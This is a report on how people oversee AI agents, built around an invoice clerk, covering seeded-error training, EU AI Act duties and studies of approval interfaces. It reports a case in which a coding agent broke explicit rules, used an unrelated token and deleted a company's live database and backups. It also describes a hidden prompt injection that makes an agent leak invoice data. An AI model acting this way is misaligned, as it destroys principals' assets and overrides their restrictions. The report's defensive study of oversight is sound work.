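General AI-literacy courses teach people what AI is, how it works and where it tends to go wrong. They are much easier to run than a seeded-error programme, because one course can serve a whole company. In theory, people who know that an agent can produce a well-written but wrong answer will check its work more carefully.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this kind of education and makes some sensible suggestions for its content. For example, a course could teach people that a language model's explanations may be inconsistent or may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It could also replace benchmark scores, which mean little to most users, with plain summaries of how well a system is likely to perform. The paper does not test whether these proposals help people find errors.

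Training can raise AI-literacy scores. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who completed a role-playing exercise about how developers train a language model scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They scored higher on understanding data and AI concepts, but not significantly higher on recognising when AI was trying to persuade them. The study was about persuasion and did not measure how many of an AI's mistakes people caught.

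The spacecraft experiments give a rough idea of how much it helps just to know that an aid can fail. Every student knew this, but some had only been warned about it. Most of that group missed the aid's first failure in the 2008 experiment, but only a fifth accepted its first wrong diagnosis in the 2010 one. A good course would teach much more than that warning, but its effect may be just as unreliable if its main message is that AI makes mistakes and people should check.

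Professional training in the subject doesn't reliably protect people either. In *AI Knows Best?*, the tutors' advantage over people recruited online was no longer significant when the AI explained its answers with written reasons alone, but it was significant when the AI also highlighted parts of the text. A course that taught people to distrust fluent reasons might help. A firm could test this by giving the course to a random half of its clerks and comparing how many deliberately planted errors each half caught.

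### Processing some invoices by hand

Regular practice without the agent could keep the veteran's skills fresh and let the newcomer develop them. It makes people work out the answer for themselves, and some of their mistakes will resemble the agent's. This is probably why, in Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who learned without AI did better on later questions about finding errors.

A clerk may need more of this practice when the agent does more of the work. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared three aids with different degrees of automation and found that people did worse when they returned to manual work after using the most automated one. This suggests that a clerk whose agent posts invoices by itself needs more practice than one whose agent only drafts entries. Bainbridge (1983) adds that a person taking over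 from a failed machine needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. A clerk who has to take over 200 invoices with no warning will not be more skilled or less busy.

None of these experiments tested whether manual practice helps people catch a machine's errors, and the airline pilots' results are a reason to choose the practice carefully. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults. A clerk would also learn little from entering 20 routine bills from the same supplier, and more from handling disputed part-payments, credit notes and repairs that might count as improvements.

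Manual practice can also test the agent. Suppose the clerk enters 20 invoices a week without seeing the agent's version, and a colleague then compares the two sets. Any difference means the clerk or the agent made a mistake. Over 50 weeks this covers 1,000 invoices, and if the agent's error rate is 2%, it will get about 20 of them wrong. Since the clerk never saw the agent's answers, automation bias can't have hidden those errors. If the firm chooses mostly difficult cases, though, the result will overstate the agent's usual error rate.

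### A seeded-error programme for the clerk

A firm could combine these methods. Before supervising the agent, the clerk would spend a morning with a copy of the accounting system in which the agent makes each known kind of mistake at least once. These would include swapped digits, wrong tax codes, a credit note entered as a bill, a missing second bill and a note recording a confirmation email that the agent never sent. The trainer would let the clerk miss some of the mistakes before showing them the evidence and where to find it.

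After that, the firm would add two seeded errors a day to the clerk's normal queue, at random times. The programme would work roughly like this:

1. A colleague copies a recent bill and entry, changes one detail, and keeps a list of the changes. The agent's usual notes stay attached, so the seeded entry looks like any other.
2. The accounting system blocks payment of the seeded entry, whatever the clerk decides, and removes it from the books afterwards.
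3. As soon as the clerk approves the entry or sends it back, a message reveals that it was a test and shows the bill and the error together. The clerk doesn't waste time writing to the supplier.
4. The firm records which kinds of error the clerk caught, along with false alarms on ordinary invoices.

The clerk should know that the programme exists but not which invoices are tests. Employers would also be wise to keep the results out of decisions about pay and discipline, at least at first, because a clerk who fears punishment for each miss has a good reason to send back anything doubtful.

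Two extra invoices take about three minutes to check, plus a little time for the feedback. If the agent's real error rate is 0.1%, they raise the share of wrong invoices in the queue from one in 1,000 to about one in 90. The clerk would then see a wrong invoice a couple of times a day instead of once a week. This should reduce the prevalence effect, although any one kind of error might still be very rare.

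The firm could instead have somebody recheck a sample of the invoices the clerk has approved. This finds real errors, but slowly. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the clerk catches half, only about one approved invoice in 100 contains an error. Seeding measures the detection rate much faster, because the firm already knows where the errors are.

### How many seeded errors are enough

After two weeks, the clerk will have seen 20 seeded errors. If they caught ten, the estimated detection rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining data before judging an individual screener.

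When the clerk catches half of *n* seeded errors, a standard method (the Wilson interval) gives a margin of error of

0.98 ÷ √(*n* + 3.84)

on either side. The table shows how slowly the estimate improves at two seeded errors a day.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% | 2 weeks |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | 10 weeks |
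| 200 | 100 | 43% to 57% | 20 weeks |

About 100 seeded errors are enough for a useful overall estimate, but not for judging each kind of error separately. With four kinds and 25 examples of each, the margin of error for each kind is about 18 percentage points either way. Even if a clerk caught all 20 fraudulent changes of bank details in a test, the true detection rate could be as low as 84%.

Measuring improvement takes longer still. If a clerk catches ten of 20 errors before a course and 14 of 20 afterwards, the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the firm would need about 93 seeded errors before the course and 93 after. A firm with ten clerks could collect that many in about a week before the course and a week after, but it would learn the group's average improvement rather than any one clerk's.

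Training can also raise the detection rate simply by making people more suspicious. Suppose the clerk's detection rate rises from 50% to 70% while false alarms rise from 5% to 13% of good invoices. Sensitivity, *d′*, is still about 1.6, so the clerk is no better at telling good invoices from bad.

The extra suspicion might still be worthwhile if errors are common and the clerk has time to handle more false alarms. With the invented costs used earlier and a 2% error rate, it would avoid another $320 of losses a day and add $94 in false-alarm costs. But sorting out the extra false alarms would take more than two and a half hours, which the clerk doesn't have. At a 0.1% error rate, it would avoid only $16 of losses and cost about six times that.

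### When seeded errors teach the wrong habit

A wrong amount is the easiest error to plant, because a computer can swap two digits automatically. If all the planted errors are wrong amounts, the clerk will learn to compare amounts and may pay less attention to everything else.

Suppose that 40% of the agent's real errors are wrong amounts and 60% are wrong tax codes, and that the clerk originally catches half of each. After months of seeded wrong amounts, the clerk catches 90% of those but only 30% of wrong tax codes. The overall detection rate is

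0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%

The firm's records show a rise from 50% to 90%, but the real improvement is four percentage points. If wrong amounts made up only 30% of real errors, the overall rate would have fallen to 48%. These figures are invented. In the spacecraft experiments, however, practice on one kind of failure did not carry over to another.

The mix of seeded errors should resemble the mix of real ones. The firm can learn about real errors from suppliers' complaints, rechecked samples and the clerk's manual practice. Complaints give a biased picture, because a supplier is more likely to complain about an underpayment than an overpayment. The firm should update the mix when the agent changes, since a new version may stop swapping digits and start misreading credit notes.

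Clerks may also learn to recognise the tests. A seeded bill might have no matching email or a slightly different file name. Clerks would then catch nearly all the seeded errors without getting better at finding real ones. To check for this, a colleague who knows about the programme but not the answers could try to pick out the seeded entries without opening the bills. If the colleague does better than chance, the firm needs to disguise the seeded entries better.

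No training programme can include a mistake that nobody has thought of. Training exercises would probably not have included the mistake made by the agent that used an import function with no duplicate check. A firm can add such a case after discovering it, but a trainee's high score on planted errors applies only to the kinds of error the firm has planted.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on training and oversight, and the EU weakened the training rule, Article 4, in 2026. Article 4 applies to any firm that uses AI at work, including one that uses the invoice agent. It used to require firms to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July, firms only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The amendment cites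 the burden on firms, especially smaller ones. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the change as a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems, though the 2026 amendments delayed them without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what a system's design must let its overseers do, and the Commission's *Article 26* page covers whom a firm may assign to oversee the system.

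| Article | Who must act | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and users of any AI system | Measures to support the AI literacy of their staff | Already applies |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
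| 26 | Firms that use high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to systems used in eight sensitive areas, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Most office agents, including one that enters supplier invoices, probably fall outside these areas. But another law firm, Gowling WLG, warns that the rules cover more business software than firms might expect, particularly in human resources, personal insurance and financial risk scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants, for example, could well be high-risk.

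A firm can't avoid the rules by having somebody approve each decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

The requirement about automation bias may do little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the 2008 spacecraft experiment, knowing that the aid could be wrong did not stop most of the students from following it.

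Article 26 could have more effect because it requires competence, but it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A certificate from an AI-literacy course would show that an overseer had received some training. Their results on a test with 100 realistic planted errors would be much better evidence that they could do the job.

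## Interfaces and approval points that help people find errors

The same clerk may catch an error on one screen and miss it on another because the screens show different evidence. Designers can help people find errors before the agent starts, while it runs and after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who supervised agents at all three stages. They set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results.

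Nobody has tested the designs described below on invoice clerks. Tests on other groups suggest that a better interface helps a little, and that the most dependable protection comes from limits on what the agent can do that apply even when nobody is monitoring it.

### Three studies of an agent's record

Most agents show their users an action trace, a record of steps, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find errors using a trace. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, who worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

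In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The most common problem in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's record, which listed three added items, but the basket held only two. These figures combine the person's and the agent's failures, so they aren't detection rates.

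Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation version was a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished answers were correct.

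| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The rates of 39% and 65% represent nine and 15 wrong answers caught out of 23, a difference of six. Each summary was also tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done well partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

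The third study was a fairer test. It compared the ordinary trace with an interface that combined the specification and the full trace, linking each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people used each interface to judge four answers, half of which were wrong, and took just under four minutes per answer on average.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came from right answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of these with the old interface and none with the new.

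Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271. But they were no faster at approving right answers, which make up 98% of the clerk's queue, so an interface like this would save the clerk almost no time.

The new interface also made people more confident when they were wrong. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the old interface. The 4.8 was also higher than their confidence when they correctly rejected a wrong answer (4.2). The study had so few people that the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence was barely statistically significant. *Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes perceived oversight (how well people think they have checked) from effective oversight (whether they dealt with the error). The new interface seems to have improved only perceived oversight.

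### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, but the agent made a mistake in carrying out one of them.

The invoice agent has the same steps for every bill: read it, find the order, choose an account and enter the amount. It follows them when it enters £1,780 correctly and when it misreads the figure as £7,180. If *e* is the error rate, *w* the share of wrong entries that come with a reasonable-looking process, and *g* the share of right entries that do, then the chance that such an entry is wrong is

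*e* × *w* ÷ (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *g*)

Suppose that *e*, the share of entries that are wrong, is 2%, and that the agent's steps look reasonable for every correct entry and for 95% of wrong ones. A clerk who reads the steps and finds nothing odd should lower their estimate of the chance of an error only from 2% to 1.9%. The clerk has learned almost nothing about whether the entry is right, though reading the steps may feel like a thorough check.

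A list of requirements can mislead in a similar way. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the list did too. In the third study, such requirements had a green tick, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. An agent that has misread a bill as £7,180 would still tick "amount matches the bill". The tick would be more reliable if it were based on a separate source, such as the amount on the original order.

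The list of assumptions looks more useful because it shows choices that the agent had to make and a person might have made differently. For example, a clerk who reads "treated the roof work as a repair" can see which judgement to question. Six of the 12 participants in the second study praised the list, and two used it to find errors.

Reviewers still need to see some of the process. Participants found the specification disorienting without the steps, and went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries. Some mistakes also show only in the process, such as the agent's use of an import function that skipped the duplicate check. An invoice screen could show only departures from the usual steps, though nobody in these studies tried that.

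### Planning before the run

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how they split the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies based on planning, but planning did not help people as much with correcting such actions once they became visible.

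That is still a useful result, because preventing errors leaves fewer for people to catch. Suppose the clerk catches half of the agent's four errors a day, so two get through. If better planning halved the errors, only one would get through at the same catch rate. Without the planning, the clerk would have to catch 75% of the errors to do as well, and people didn't reach that rate with any interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies.

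A plan can mislead people, just as a record of steps can. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill, in a simulation where the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. This worked well when the plan was good and the person stepped in when necessary as the agent carried it out. But people too easily trusted plans that merely seemed plausible.

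Asking the clerk to approve "read the bills, match the orders, post the entries" would therefore achieve little. A better planning screen would prompt the clerk for information the agent can't access, such as which suppliers are in dispute and which bills usually come in two parts. Users of agents already tend to suggest similar fixes. When Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would prevent a failure from recurring, 36% of the remedies were changes to the agent's instructions, more than any other kind.

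### Watching the agent at work

The best evidence on live supervision by people who weren't software specialists comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are designs that manipulate a website's users, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. The researchers recruited 22 adults through social media and word of mouth, most of them with university degrees. Each participant did eight tasks alone on mock websites and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Every website contained one of 16 dark patterns, and the researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about.

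The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its own table shows a benefit in only ten. In those ten, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. In two tasks they avoided it less often, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way. Some of the gains were large. For instance, 80% avoided a harmful default setting when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone.

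The agent itself may be responsible for many of the avoided manipulations. In the researchers' earlier tests, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people supervised it, each of the first 11 was avoided in 91% to 100% of runs, compared with 25% to 82% for the five that the person had to decide. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

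The study also couldn't measure false alarms, because every website contained a manipulation. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it. A clerk who stopped the agent whenever it surprised them would also interrupt a lot of correct work.

Supervising an agent narrowed people's attention. When supervising, they reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as they did. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

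This suggests putting the reason for an action next to the action, and showing the alternatives the agent rejected. However, the participants watched recordings that they could only pause or skip. People with full control of a live agent might do better, or might have more to attend to.

If nobody can watch everything, the agent could pause at intervals for the person to confirm its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of these pauses as a scheduling problem. When people confirm only at the end, one early error can spoil everything after it, but confirming each step is tedious. According to a blog post by Changkun, the intermediate confirmations in the study cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

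A simplified version shows why the best interval lies in between. Suppose each check takes *c* minutes, each step goes wrong with probability *p*, and redoing a step takes *r* minutes. With a check every *k* steps, an error spoils about half an interval on average, so the cost per step is roughly

*c* ÷ *k* + *p* × *r* × *k* ÷ 2

The total time spent checking and redoing work is lowest when the clerk checks every *k* = √(2*c* ÷ (*p* × *r*)) steps, where *c* is the time per check, *p* is the chance that a step goes wrong, and *r* is the time to redo a step. If a check takes two minutes, redoing a step takes one, and one step in 200 goes wrong, the clerk should check about every 28 steps. Checking and redoing would take about 14 minutes per 100 steps, compared with 27 minutes for a single check at the end and 200 for a check at every step.

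The formula assumes that the clerk notices every error at the next check, but the rest of the evidence makes this doubtful. It also assumes that steps can be redone, which isn't true of a payment to a fraudster. Payments therefore have to be checked before the money leaves, even if the last check was recent.

### Making people think first

Interfaces can also make people form their own view before they see or accept the agent's. Designers call prompts that do this cognitive forcing functions. For example, an approval screen could hide the agent's figure until the clerk has typed in the amount on the bill. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that such prompts can reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making.

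That is encouraging, but advice on a decision is different from a long piece of finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention these prompts only as something to try in future. For invoices, the prompts should work best on errors the clerk can see in the bill, because typing the amount forces the clerk to read it. They would not help the clerk notice a second bill that the agent never entered.

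These checks also take time. If typing the amount takes ten seconds, doing it for all 200 invoices adds 33 minutes to an already overfull day. The clerk would probably also start copying figures without thinking. A firm could ask for this check only on large payments and changes of bank details, where mistakes cost the most.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Some actions are too fast and too damaging for any of this to help. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire live database and attached backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the deletion from an account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The outage lasted 30 hours.

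A login problem stopped the agent during a routine job in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and looked for a token (a kind of password for programs) that would let it. According to a post on bubbles.town, it found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave permission to delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, stored the backups in the same volume and didn't ask for confirmation before deleting a volume.

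Crane had given the agent explicit rules against destructive actions. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Crane published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had broken these rules and guessed instead of checking. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the rules didn't stop it.

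*« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how Crane blamed the software's suppliers and many people online blamed Crane. Whoever was at fault, a person watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. A confirmation prompt might have helped, but Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were prompted to confirm.

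Several limits could have prevented the loss even with nobody watching. A token that could change only domains would have blocked the deletion, backups stored elsewhere would have survived it, and a delay before deletion would have left time to cancel. Railway later reported that it had added such a delay and had recovered the data, though PocketOS couldn't have counted on a recovery.

An accounts department can set similar limits. The agent's login could prepare payments but not release them, and the bank could hold any payment to a new account for two days. A daily cap would limit the worst case to roughly

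daily cap × days until somebody notices

With a daily cap of $20,000, the firm could lose $60,000 instead of $1 million if it took three days to notice a fraud. Someone would have to release larger payments individually, but there may be only a few of those a week.

The firm also needs to decide which actions require approval. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval, based on their impact and whether they can be reversed. Software then enforces the categories. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends reversible actions, such as drafts, where possible. By this logic, the clerk needn't approve each invoice before the agent posts it, because a wrong entry is easy to reverse, but does need to check the invoices before the payment run. Neither document tests whether people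 catch more errors this way.

### What an approval prompt should say

Even a well-placed approval prompt can leave out what the person needs to know. Hossain and colleagues give an example close to the clerk's job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains more than the totals.

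The proposed prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a sentence describing the action's consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the records behind that sentence. Those records come from a separate monitor that tracks the source of each file's contents, so the prompt doesn't depend on the agent's account.

Eighty unpaid volunteers from social media tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 people testing each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

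| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People who saw more evidence approved fewer forbidden requests, but they also turned down more legitimate ones. They were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious, since sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence prompt.

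Most of the improvement came from providing the evidence. After adjustment, the consequence prompt did about eight percentage points better than the log, with an uncertainty range from 20 points better to four points worse. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the two did equally badly, with seven of 30 approved under each.

A clerk who turned down 14% of good invoices instead of 8% would send back about 11 more a day, which would take nearly two hours to sort out. Because only 2% of invoices are wrong, compared with half of the volunteers' requests, the clerk would probably turn down fewer good invoices than this but miss a larger share of the bad ones. A firm should reserve the longer prompt for payments and messages to outsiders.

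The monitor was more effective when it could block actions by itself. In 240 simulated attacks on two small language models, it cut the number of forbidden actions carried out from 110 to 13, while legitimate jobs completed fell slightly, from 214 to 206 out of 240. But when its records were incomplete, it blocked so many actions that only 77% of legitimate jobs finished.

The monitor did far better than CURA's alarm, which caught 42% of failures, but it had an easier task. It compared actions with a stated restriction, while CURA looked for signs that the agent was failing. The monitor couldn't determine whether roof work counts as a repair. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting it block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person, with a note saying what evidence is missing. They didn't test that arrangement, or whether people would notice an incorrect consequence statement.

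### Checks that fit the work

Experts in a subject often have their own quick checks, and a good interface would make these easier. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes some used by scientists at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists are not office workers, and the field study did not measure what share of errors they caught, but their difficulties resemble the clerk's.

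The first case concerns auditing finished work. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. Because that fly was typical, the answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's automatic test. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. Similarly, an agent that estimated a firm's average payment delay from a single supplier could be right by luck one month and wrong the next.

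Reviewing the agents' whole process can take far too long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about US presidents' birthplaces. Reading those messages would take about half an hour. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of the answer to see the steps behind it.

To monitor the analysis, the laboratory's lead researcher relied on a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right leg movements. The legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis, and the researcher can see this without reading any code.

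Bookkeepers have similar checks. If the agent enters £1,780 as £7,180, the day's entries total £5,400 more than the bills. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, so an experienced bookkeeper who sees such a difference knows to look for swapped digits. The check works only if the total for the bills comes from somewhere other than the agent's own reading, such as the suppliers' statements.

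No single check catches every error. The fly graph can look normal even when every label is off by one video frame, and a total can match even when the agent has used the wrong tax code. A screen could show several checks, chosen by people who know the accounts.

The last difficulty in the laboratory was steering, or deciding how much to tell the agent in advance. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but it cost more to run. Detailed instructions also take work to write, and a clerk who had to spell out every accounting rule might prefer to enter the invoices by hand.

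Passi and Singh conclude that firms shouldn't make one user responsible for all of this. Somebody has to give the clerk time to investigate and the authority to stop the agent. A clerk who expects trouble for delaying the payment run is unlikely to press a "stop" button.

### A redesigned invoice screen

Suppose the agent again misreads a £1,780 bill as £7,180. The old approval screen showed the clerk only a supplier, an order number and £7,180. The new screen shows the bill beside the entry, with the amount highlighted and the order amount below it. It also says, "This will pay £7,180 on Friday, £5,400 more than the order." It has no green ticks, and it hides the agent's usual steps unless the clerk opens them.

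The table marks each feature as tested or only plausible. "Tested" means that people used something similar in an experiment, though not on invoices. It doesn't necessarily mean that the feature worked.

| Feature | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A page where the clerk lists exceptions before the run | Tested | Agents took fewer problematic actions when people planned first |
| Highlighted evidence beside the entry | Tested as part of a larger design | People caught no more errors and became more confident in the ones they missed |
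| A list of the agent's assumptions | Tested with a list of requirements | People caught more errors in a small, uneven comparison but not in the follow-up |
| A sentence stating what a payment will do | Tested | People approved fewer forbidden requests than with a short description; the advantage over a full log is uncertain |
| Typing the amount before seeing the agent's, for large payments | Only plausible | Similar prompts reduced overreliance on AI in other decisions |
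| Totals from outside the agent | Only plausible | Biologists use a comparable check |
| A "correct this" button beside "approve" and "reject" | Only plausible | Some of Magentic-UI's users asked for a third option |
| A payment cap and a delay for new bank accounts | Only plausible | Railway added a delay to deletions after the PocketOS incident |

Eight features may be too many. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who oversaw an AI assistant, the tutors preferred a smaller set of features that they would use more often. A firm could start with the payment limits, which require none of the clerk's attention, then add the page of exceptions and the sentence about each payment.

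The firm should then test the new screen with seeded errors instead of asking the clerks whether they like it, because people can feel surer of their work without catching more errors. If ten clerks each get two seeded errors a day and the firm randomly assigns each invoice to the old or new screen, it will have about 100 errors for each screen in two working weeks, which should be enough to detect a large improvement. The firm should also compare false alarms and review times, because a screen that makes clerks send back more good invoices could cost more than it saves.
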